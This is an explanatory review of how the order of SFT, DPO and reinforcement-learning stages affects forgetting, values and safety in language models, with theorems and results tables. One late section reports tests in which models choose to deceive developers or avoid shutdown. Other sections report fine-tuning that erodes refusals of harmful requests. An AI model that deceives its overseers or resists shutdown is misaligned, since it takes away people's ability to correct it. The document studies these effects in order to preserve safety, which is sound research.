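Most developers run SFT first because reinforcement learning and DPO both work poorly from a model that rarely produces acceptable responses. This is a good reason to start with some SFT, but it doesn't show where the rest of the supervised data should go or how much of each stage's effect the next stage will erase.

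### What the later stages need from the starting model

SFT can begin from almost any model, because an example produces a gradient even if the model would never have written anything like it. Reinforcement learning updates the model from its own generations, which *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as the main difference between the two methods. If every generation fails, they all receive the same reward, so there is no better response to reinforce.

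Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the responses score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses, each either right or wrong. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts gives a mixture of right and wrong responses on about 83% of prompts. For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the figure is only 0.8%. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, calls this the cold-start problem. It recommends doing supervised fine-tuning first, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

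The reference model creates a similar dependency. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r/β) in DPO's optimal solution can multiply a response's probability by at most e^10, or about 22,000. A response with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model can then reach at most about 2 in 100,000. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a penalty that anchors the model to a reference, and reinforcement learning with this penalty has the same limit. Developers therefore usually run SFT first, to get a reference model that gives good responses a reasonable probability.

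Running DPO before SFT does not remove the need for an earlier supervised step. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied DPO followed by SFT, but they first had to make a reference model by supervised training on the preferred responses in the preference data.

Reinforcement learning requires a starting model that succeeds often enough, and a strong pretrained model may do so without SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as did one group of OLMo 3 models. *UFT*, a 2025 paper on combining SFT and reinforcement learning, also describes reinforcement learning as depending heavily on the base model's strength.

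How much SFT a weaker model needs depends partly on whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities, which remains disputed. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites one project in which reinforcement learning produced abilities that the SFT models lacked, and another in which it only amplified existing behaviour. Verma believes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's abilities without expanding them. If so, any ability missing after pretraining has to come from supervised examples, which *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes as a way to introduce reasoning patterns that a model would not otherwise reliably produce. Niu and colleagues also cite evidence that a stronger SFT model consistently leads to a better model after large-scale reinforcement learning.

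The dependency argument is about how much running one stage first changes what the other can achieve. Forgetting, or how much the later stage erases, is a separate issue. SFT could be indispensable as a starting point and still lose most of its gains in the next stage. A short SFT stage might also be enough to start reinforcement learning, so the developer could use the remaining supervised data later.

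### A proof that DPO followed by SFT can be suboptimal

Fernando and colleagues wanted to know whether training on two losses in turn can reach the best compromise between them. They define the compromise as the lowest value of

$$\lambda L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{SFT}},$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of the preference data. Their theorem concerns DPO followed by an equally long SFT stage. For some data sets, the final model's combined loss stays above the minimum by a fixed amount, however long the two stages run.

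The theorem assumes that the model computes its probabilities from fixed, bounded features of each prompt and response, as in a language model where training changes only the output layer. Both losses are then convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and any remaining gap comes from training on the two losses in sequence.

The proof needs only one example of suitable data. It uses a model with a single weight θ, one preference pair and one SFT example, which give the losses

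$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\theta/2 + 5}\big), \qquad L_{\text{SFT}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The DPO loss falls as θ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as θ increases. With λ = 0.5, the combined loss is lowest at θ = −5.
2. A long DPO stage pushes θ below −10, where the DPO gradient has become small and further progress is slow.
3. The SFT gradient is close to its maximum there, so SFT moves the weight back quickly. Given as many steps as DPO had, it carries θ past zero.
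4. Wherever θ is zero or higher, the combined loss exceeds its minimum by more than 0.25.

This example shows that sequential training can miss a good compromise that joint training would find. The result may not hold for every pair of data sets, since the two objectives in the example push a single weight in opposite directions.

The example also doesn't favour either order, because reflecting θ about −5 exchanges the two losses. If training starts at −5 and the reference model stays fixed, SFT followed by DPO will end as far below −5 as DPO followed by SFT ends above it, with the same combined loss. The proof does give a reason to prefer joint training to either sequence.

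### Why a penalty towards the reference model is not enough

When DPO or reinforcement learning follows SFT, the SFT model serves as the reference, and training penalizes divergence from it. Fernando and colleagues argue, without a formal proof, that this penalty cannot prevent the model from forgetting what it learned in SFT when the data changes between stages.

The penalty compares the two models only on the current stage's data. Suppose SFT taught programming and the preference data consists of casual conversation. Both tasks use the same weights, so DPO can change how the model writes programs, but its loss doesn't measure that change because the data has no programming prompts. A stronger penalty would limit how much the model changes on conversations, but it might not limit how much it changes on programs.

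If SFT comes second, the preferences the model has just learned are even less protected. The ordinary SFT loss includes no reference model, so nothing in it penalizes losing them.

### Training on both objectives in one stage

The obvious alternative, which Fernando and colleagues call Mix, is to minimize the weighted sum of the two losses directly. Mix computes both losses at every step, which takes more time and memory. They proposed two methods that use fewer resources.

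ALRIGHT chooses one loss at random for each step, picking DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise. Under the assumptions of the theorem above, its gap from the best compromise shrinks to zero at a rate of log T/√T, where T is the number of steps. MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above its best value, weights the two distances by λ and 1 − λ, and trains on the loss with the larger weighted distance. It needs estimates of both best values, and it can save computation by measuring the distances only at intervals instead of at every step.

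The main comparison used Llama 3 8B with LoRA, preference pairs from a human-feedback dataset, and instruction data written by GPT-4. The table gives results for three proportions of DPO in training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The win rate is the percentage of responses that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to a baseline from the preference data's test set.

| Measure | Share of DPO | Sequential | Mix | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
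|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 25% | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU (%) | 50% | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU (%) | 75% | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |
| Win rate (%) | 25% | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate (%) | 50% | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
| Win rate (%) | 75% | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |

The two new methods raised the win rate by 20 to 31 percentage points over sequential training. Their MMLU scores ranged from 0.83 points below sequential training to 2.82 points above it. Fernando and colleagues describe the MMLU improvement as consistent, but two of the six scores were lower, and none have error bars. The evidence for joint training is therefore strong on the preference measure but weak on general knowledge.

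On the Llama model, Mix increased running time by up to 58%, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little. On the smaller Pythia-1B model, training with DPO and then SFT produced a final model that leaned towards the SFT objective, even when the DPO stage was five times as long. MAXRIGHT also let performance on one objective deteriorate when it checked the losses only once every 1,000 steps, because it trained on the other for too long.

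These experiments date from 2024 and cover DPO. More recent work has tried to combine SFT with reinforcement learning, and *UFT* merges them into a single process. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, which studied models that reason about images as well as text, found that SFT on long reasoning examples improved results on difficult questions but made responses wordy and hurt performance on easy ones, while reinforcement learning encouraged brevity and generalization. According to Niu and colleagues, the paper compared running the two in separate stages, interleaving them and shifting gradually between them, and found no synergy.

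### Does each stage damage the other in both orders?

Niu and colleagues prove a theorem for each order of SFT and reinforcement learning. They conclude that the two stages cannot be "decoupled", meaning that whichever stage runs second harms the result of the first. Unlike the argument about changing data, their analysis assumes that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution.

#### SFT followed by reinforcement learning

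The first theorem assumes that SFT has reached its optimum, so the model reproduces the distribution of responses in the SFT data exactly. Reinforcement learning then finds the exact optimum of its own objective, with the SFT model as the reference. Substituting that optimum into the SFT loss shows that the loss rises by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\, r(x,y)\Big] \;\ge\; 0,$$

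where $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts and $\mathbb{E}_y$ over the SFT model's responses to each prompt. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. C is zero only if all the responses that the SFT model gives to the same prompt earn the same reward.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the SFT stage is perfect. If the SFT loss is already at its minimum, any change to the model's probabilities must raise it, whether the change comes from reinforcement learning or anything else.

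A model can also improve while its SFT loss rises. Suppose that half the SFT responses to a question are correct and half are wrong, with rewards of 1 and −1, and that β = 1. After SFT, the model is right 50% of the time and its loss is 0.69. Reinforcement learning raises the share of correct responses to 88%, but the SFT loss rises to 1.13 because the model now assigns low probability to the wrong answers in the SFT data. Under the theorem, this counts as a loss of prior performance, even though a developer would want the change.

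#### Reinforcement learning followed by SFT

The second theorem assumes that reinforcement learning has brought the model to a local maximum of the average reward, that SFT then changes the model's probabilities by at least some minimum amount, and that the reward falls in proportion to any such change. The theorem's conclusion that SFT must lower the reward follows almost directly from these assumptions.

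A real reinforcement-learning stage may not end at such a peak. In the example above, training with the penalty ends at 88% correct, with an average reward of 0.76. SFT on correct responses alone could then bring the model close to 100% correct and its average reward close to 1. Niu and colleagues also prove a weaker result that doesn't require a peak. If the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models after and before SFT is at most B, and rewards lie between −R and R, SFT may still raise the average reward, but by at most R√(2B).

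#### The experiment

Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, using a data set of 10,657 English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. SFT made two passes through the data. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and −1 for anything else.

When SFT came first, the SFT loss on test data jumped as soon as reinforcement learning began, and eventually exceeded the original model's. When reinforcement learning came first, the reward dropped sharply once SFT began. The final average reward was 0.343, compared with 0.385 for the original model, which means accuracy fell from about 69% to 67%. The researchers accepted labels in slightly different formats for this evaluation, so a change of wording alone should not explain the drop.

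The results agree with the theorems but do not show which order is better. Niu and colleagues report the SFT loss for SFT followed by reinforcement learning and the reward for the reverse order, so the two orders cannot be compared on a common measure. A comparison would also need the accuracy of the model that finished with reinforcement learning and the SFT loss of the model that finished with SFT. Even with those numbers, distinguishing a two-point difference from seed noise would require repeated runs, because the experiment used one small model on one task.

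Niu and colleagues recommend treating SFT and reinforcement learning as a joint optimization problem. Their recommendation fits the DPO results of Fernando and colleagues, but the experiment on Qwen3 did not include a jointly trained model.

The choice of order also depends on what a developer wants to keep. If the SFT data contains mistakes or mediocre answers, a rise in loss on that data is acceptable and may be useful. If the data teaches a required format or rare facts, the same rise may be harmful. A fair comparison of orders should therefore test format-following and factual recall directly, as well as report both training objectives.

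### Which stage sets the values a model expresses?

Training can also change a model's opinions, including in stages intended for other purposes. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) tracked these changes through SFT and then preference optimization. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. They define drift as the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints.

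SFT had a large effect, and the choice of data determined its direction. On immigration, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral response from the 3B Llama model by 0.38. Most of this increase came in the first 9% of training steps. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction data set, changed that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the data sets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

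The researchers then applied three preference methods to the SFT models: DPO; proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm; and SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model. The table gives the largest drift in any stance after training on UltraFeedback, a common preference data set.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
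| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization rarely changes the values set by SFT. This describes DPO well, but SimPO produced a drift of 0.27, which is not negligible compared with the 0.38 that SFT produced in the example above.

The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the data. The two responses in a standard preference pair usually express similar opinions and differ more in style, so comparing them provides little information about values. To test this explanation, the researchers generated opposing responses to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. When DPO rewarded support for immigration, the 3B Llama model's probability of expressing support rose by 0.53. When DPO rewarded opposition, the model shifted only partway toward opposition and did not adopt it as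 its main stance. SimPO raised support by 0.15 when it rewarded support.

PPO barely changed the model in either direction, with support drifting by 0.00 and −0.02. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger drifts. The order of the stages matters here because SFT comes first and supplies the reference model, so the penalty keeps PPO close to the values SFT set.

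All of these runs put SFT first, so they cannot separate the effect of SFT from the effect of being the first stage. If the order were reversed, preference optimization would act on a pretrained model that had not yet acquired the SFT data's opinions, and SFT would be the last stage that could change the model's opinions. The early, rapid drift during SFT suggests that it might overwrite what preference optimization had established, but only a run in that order could confirm this. Developers who keep the usual order have reason to check the opinions in the SFT data, even when it is meant only to teach instruction following. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and others, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that the pattern extends from values to safety.

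## Does safety training survive the training that follows it?

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model, even on harmless data, can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. One explanation, which *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarizes, is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. If a refusal depends on its opening words, later training can remove it with a small change to those words.

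That finding concerns forgetting in one order. Two later projects trained models in both orders and reached opposite conclusions about whether safety gains last.

### Safety tasks before and after capability tasks

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* describes experiments on the pretrained Llama 2 7B model. The researchers used SFT to train it on one capability task and one safety task, in both orders. The three capability tasks were:

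- ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with four options;
- CommonsenseQA (CQA), which has five options per question;
- CommonsenseQA 2.0 (CQA2), which has yes-or-no answers.

The three safety tasks were:

- ToxiGenQA, which asks whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic;
- BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a text doesn't contain the answer;
- SaFeRDialogues, which teaches graceful replies to someone who objects to an offensive remark.

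Each stage ran for 100 steps at the same learning rate, and the results are averages over three seeds. The paper's text gives 2,261 training examples for every task, but its data summary lists about 2,240 for five of them and 6,306 for SaFeRDialogues. The table shows final accuracy for seven of the nine pairs.

| Capability task | Safety task | Safety accuracy, safety last | Safety accuracy, safety first | Capability accuracy, safety last | Capability accuracy, safety first |
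|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQA | BBQ | 97.75 | 51.16 | 53.40 | 71.32 |
| ARC | BBQ | 97.65 | 54.56 | 76.19 | 77.64 |
| CQA2 | BBQ | 98.18 | 84.49 | 53.71 | 59.43 |
| CQA2 | ToxiGenQA | 91.04 | 53.11 | 51.79 | 60.60 |
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 90.79 | 84.29 | 77.11 | 75.15 |
| CQA2 | SaFeRDialogues | 98.73 | 93.10 | 62.08 | 60.17 |
| CQA | SaFeRDialogues | 96.70 | 96.62 | 70.30 | 70.02 |

Safety accuracy was higher when safety training came last in all nine pairs, by an average of 17.8 points. Capability accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average with this order, though it was slightly higher in four pairs. The drop was large in one case, where BBQ training after CQA reduced CQA accuracy by 16.87 points.

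Forgetting accounts for almost all of the order effect on safety. A model trained on BBQ alone scored 98.01%, and models that had first learned a capability task scored between 97.65% and 98.18% after the same BBQ training, so the earlier training made little difference to the safety stage. A researcher who ran only one order in these experiments could have predicted the result of the other quite well, unlike in the second invented case in the first section.

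SaFeRDialogues lost at most 4.36 points. It is the only one of the six tasks in which the model writes free text, which a classifier scores for toxicity. The researchers think these differences may explain the milder forgetting. The larger drops on other tasks may also be partly due to the model forgetting the answer format. After training on CQA2, which taught the model to answer "yes" or "no" to everything, its accuracy on ToxiGenQA was 53.11%, close to chance for a test with two answers.

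The researchers then added a third stage that returned to the safety task. Training on only 5% of the original safety data, or roughly 110 examples for BBQ and ToxiGenQA, nearly restored the earlier safety accuracy, with a minor loss on the capability task. This suggests that capability training had suppressed much of the safety behaviour without erasing it. Training a fresh model on the same 110 examples would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

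#### Uneven forgetting across groups

The researchers also measured forgetting separately for each demographic group in the test questions. They define biased forgetting as a group's forgetting minus the average. The largest value was 10.09 points, when training on CQA2 followed training on ToxiGenQA.

Similar groups lost the most after training on different capability tasks. This is stronger evidence than a gap alone, because some group will nearly always lose more than the average. On ToxiGenQA, forgetting was greatest for statements about Muslims after all three tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were often among the five worst of 13 groups. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 between the group rankings after ARC and CQA and 0.46 between those after ARC and CQA2. On BBQ, questions about age and disability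 were consistently among the four worst of nine categories. A developer who checks only average safety after a later stage could miss these losses.

#### Curvature and learning rates

To test whether sharply curved losses lead to more forgetting, the researchers estimated the maximum curvature of each task's loss after training the model on that task alone, using 50 random training examples. BBQ and ToxiGenQA had much higher curvature than the capability tasks, while SaFeRDialogues had lower curvature and less forgetting. A linear fit on curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting.

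This result supports training sharply curved tasks later, but it comes from only six tasks. BBQ and ToxiGenQA differ from the others in content as well as curvature, so the fit can't show that curvature caused their forgetting.

Higher learning rates in the second stage caused more forgetting of the first task. The first-stage rate had mixed effects, as a higher rate reduced forgetting on BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased it on ToxiGenQA. The researchers suspect that ToxiGenQA training had not converged at the lowest rate, where accuracy reached only 73%.

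### Six orders of harmless tasks

A developer who releases a model can't choose what customers train it on afterwards. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) studied this situation using chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that already had safety training. They fine-tuned the models on three tasks (code completion, summaries of German news and science questions) in all six possible orders. Each stage used SFT with LoRA on 5,000 examples.

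They then gave each model 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test, and an automated judge decided whether the model had complied. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for each final task, averaged over the two orders that end with it.

| Last task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.1 | 5.8 |
| Code | 62.5 | 22.1 |
| German summaries | 68.2 | 30.9 |
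| Science questions | 75.4 | 47.7 |

Every order made both models less safe. For Llama, the final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, although all six models had trained on the same three data sets. Three seeds of one order had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of that range. Repeating the Mistral runs with another seed gave the same ranking of last tasks. The rate also rose in all six orders on Gemma-2-9B, but only from 2.1% to between 5.8% and 15.4%.

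The effect of a task depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points as the first task, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points as the last. Later training could also reverse some of the increase. In one order on Mistral, the rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final code stage. No person checked the judge's labels, so part of that fall could come from incoherent answers rather than safer ones.

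Refusals became rarer in general. The original Llama model refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, but an average of 12.3% after the three tasks. Some of the caution this model lost was therefore unwanted, which a score for harmful answers alone would not show.

These runs show that the order of later stages can matter even when none of those stages concerns safety. Safety training came first in every run, so we can't tell from them what would happen if it came last.

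### An agent experiment in which safety lasted

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same erosion in agents, models that take actions with software tools. He used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without saying by how much. In another, the user asks it to free disk space without saying which files matter. A safe agent looks for the missing information or asks the user before it acts.

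The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B. Their developers had already trained them for safety, but they usually acted at the first opportunity and scored poorly on safety. Plaut therefore gave them new safety training before testing whether the new training would last.

To build the training data, he ran 27 models on the tasks and had two evaluator models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. He then made separate sets of DPO pairs for safety and helpfulness. He trained with LoRA and repeated each configuration with three seeds, each of which split the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing. Models trained on one evaluator's scores were tested with the other, so that they couldn't succeed by learning an evaluator's quirks.

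The table gives averages over the four models and both evaluators, calculated from Plaut's scores for the individual models. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point in each stage.

| Training | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 | 2.21 |
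| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Both in one stage | 2.13 | 1.67 | 1.97 | 1.71 |

#### How much persisted

If S stands for safety training and H for helpfulness training, Plaut defines the persistence of safety as

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}.$$

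The value is 0 if the second stage leaves the model no safer than helpfulness training alone would have, and 1 if the second stage doesn't reduce safety. With the averages for β = 0.05, it is (2.24 − 1.48)/(2.39 − 1.48), or about 84%. Plaut reports an average of 84% for both values of β, with individual models between 64% and 105%. Runs with larger LoRA matrices gave averages of 80% and 92%.

This formula measures gains relative to the helpfulness-only model, whereas the usual definition of persistence uses the starting model as the baseline. The choice of baseline makes little difference for safety, since the usual definition also gives about 85%.

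For helpfulness, the corresponding figures were 11% and 4%. These low figures mean that helpfulness training beforehand gave almost no protection against the drop in helpfulness that safety training causes. There was no earlier gain for safety training to erase, because helpfulness training alone left the average helpfulness score at 2.21, compared with 2.22 before.

The two orders produced similar safety scores. Putting safety first gave a score 0.11 higher at β = 0.05 and 0.07 lower at β = 0.1, while safety training of any kind raised the score by at least 0.6. Safety training dominated whether it came first or last, unlike in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, where the last stage usually had the advantage.

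#### The trade-off and the caveats

Across all training configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. A linear fit explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77), and the results of joint training on both qualities still fell near that line. Better combinations were possible, since GPT-5.1 scored well on both and its attempts were in the training data. Joint training used far fewer pairs, about 2,000 to 3,600 compared with at least 10,000 for each separate quality, so its weak results may reflect a shortage of data.

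Plaut warns that he tested only DPO with LoRA, on one benchmark and with models well behind the best available. He also cannot explain the mechanism and has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective in general, in which case safety would have survived simply because the second stage changed little. He doubts that the training was ineffective, but it remains a serious possibility because helpfulness training alone left the score unchanged. Helpfulness training did have some effect after safety training, when there was more room for improvement, raising the score from 1.48 to 1.62 at β = 0.05.

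### Why did the experiments disagree?

Plaut presents his work as a study of a different setting, not as a contradiction of earlier results. His experiments differ from the earlier ones in several ways, and no one has yet varied those differences separately.

Whether safety training survives may depend most on how safety is defined. In ToolEmu, an agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training puts little pressure on the model to drop that behaviour. A total refusal also scores 3 for safety but 0 for helpfulness, so the same training would strongly discourage it. Plaut similarly suggests that safety persists because safety training produces a model that is already close to a local optimum for helpfulness.

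Plaut's second stage also penalized movement away from the safety-trained model, which the SFT experiments did not. Such a penalty applies only on the current stage's data, as Fernando and colleagues argued, but Plaut used the same tasks in both stages, so the penalty applied on the tasks used for safety training.

Plaut rejects the penalty as a full explanation because his safety stage used the same penalty and still changed the models substantially. However, the helpfulness data may have put less pressure on safety. The two scores were almost uncorrelated in that data (R² = 0.01), so the more helpful response in a pair was not usually the riskier one.

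LoRA alone cannot explain the difference. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used it, and safety fell in every order they tried.

DPO does not always preserve safety either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared checkpoints from successive stages of the 7B OLMo 3 models and found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the instruction-following and the reasoning branch. In the instruction branch, the rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% in the pretrained model to 3.0% after SFT, then rose to 3.9% after DPO and reinforcement learning. On AILuminate, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then rose to 9.8% over the same stages.

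Most of the OLMo gain therefore lasted, about 97% on the first test and 84% on the second. But later stages can contain safety data of their own, which weakens this as evidence of persistence. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) followed the OLMo 3 recipe for its own models, and about 26,000 of its 270,000 DPO pairs concerned safety. The OLMo branches also differ in data and objectives, so comparing the checkpoints cannot isolate the effect of any one method.

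Running SFT and DPO on the same agent tasks, in both orders, would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the kind of safety being trained. Until someone does this, the 84% figure is a poor guide to chat models or to later stages that use SFT.

### Safety training after reasoning training

If later training erodes safety, a developer can put safety training last, but that may damage what the model learned earlier. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They applied SFT on 1,000 safety examples to s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct.

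They compared two kinds of safety data. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought about such questions. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that received harmful answers.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
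|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal then nearly eliminated them, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain preserved 69% of the reasoning gain but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, which is the same quantity as forgetting.

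The loss of accuracy depended on the model as well as the data. Training a DeepSeek reasoning model on SafeChain reduced its accuracy on a graduate-level science test by only 1 point and its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data close to a model's usual style does less damage. On a third model, LIMO, SafeChain reduced accuracy by 8 points and increased harmful answers from 29.5% to 30.5%.

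The fixed thought in DirectRefusal may also have taught the model to stop thinking early on every question, which would explain the large loss. But short reasoning is not necessarily harmful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a project in which shorter reasoning traces in the safety data gave a better balance. It also cites a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* begins with SFT on safety reasoning, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

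Huang and colleagues tested only one order, with reasoning data before safety data. The reverse order does not look safe. Qwen-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to only 16.7% of the questions before reasoning training, but it lost most of that safety afterward. A full comparison would train the model on the 1,000 safety examples first and the reasoning data second, then measure both safety and reasoning ability.

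### Can earlier training protect safety better?

Developers could also start safety training before post-training. Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the pretraining text contained about AI systems. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. In another, a similar share described AIs that act badly. A third version removed most discussion of AI, and a fourth used ordinary text.

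The researchers tested the models with questions that offer two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% with the good examples, 51% with the bad ones and 31% with AI content removed. On questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the good examples reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

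The difference from pretraining remained after all the models went through the same SFT and DPO, with about 150,000 safety examples in the SFT stage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with good examples.

The effect of the bad examples did not last in the same way, and after post-training the model that had seen them chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. An early stage can thus change how a model responds to later training, and measuring only whether its effects persist would miss this.

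The timing of the good examples mattered less than their presence. Models that saw them throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in the last 1% of pretraining. Adding them late also took only about a tenth as much synthetic text. Developers could therefore try adding the examples to an existing pretrained model.

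The later safety data may explain part of this persistence, because it dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking. Post-training slightly raised misalignment in the model with good examples, and Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to this mismatch. Safety data aimed at the tested behaviours might have narrowed the gap between the models.

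The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability tests. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat with different seeds, so some of that difference could be random variation between runs. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which many current models undergo. The two-option questions measure what a model says it would do. The experiments did not test whether the benefit would survive a longer series of stages or appear in an agent's actions.

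## What happens when two preference objectives are trained one after the other?

Developers often want a model to satisfy several preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and can run DPO on each in turn. All stages then use the same method, which removes a confounder present in comparisons between SFT and DPO. In an idealized version of this procedure, the order makes no difference.

### An ideal case without an order effect

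Suppose that stage A has reward $r_A$, and that stage B has reward $r_B$ and uses the result of A as its reference model. If both stages reach the exact optimum of the DPO objective from a starting model $\pi_0$, each contributes a factor of exp(r/β), and the final model is

$$\pi_{AB}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_A(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\exp\!\big(r_B(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Swapping the stages only swaps the last two factors. If A doubles the odds of one response against another and B triples them, the odds rise sixfold in either order. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran et al., 2024) uses this property to justify training for helpfulness and then safety, or the reverse. Joint training on the sum of the two rewards also gives the same result, so resetting the reference model does not by itself erase the first objective.

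A real training stage departs from this ideal because it makes only one or two passes through a few thousand pairs and also changes the model's responses to other prompts. How much order matters in practice depends on how large these departures are.

### Four pairs of objectives in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA and DPO on two objectives in turn, in both orders. They used four data sets:

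- HH-RLHF has separate sets of prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, with less than 1% overlap and no pairs whose labels contradict each other.
- HelpSteer2 has ratings for verbosity, the amount of detail in a response, and coherence.
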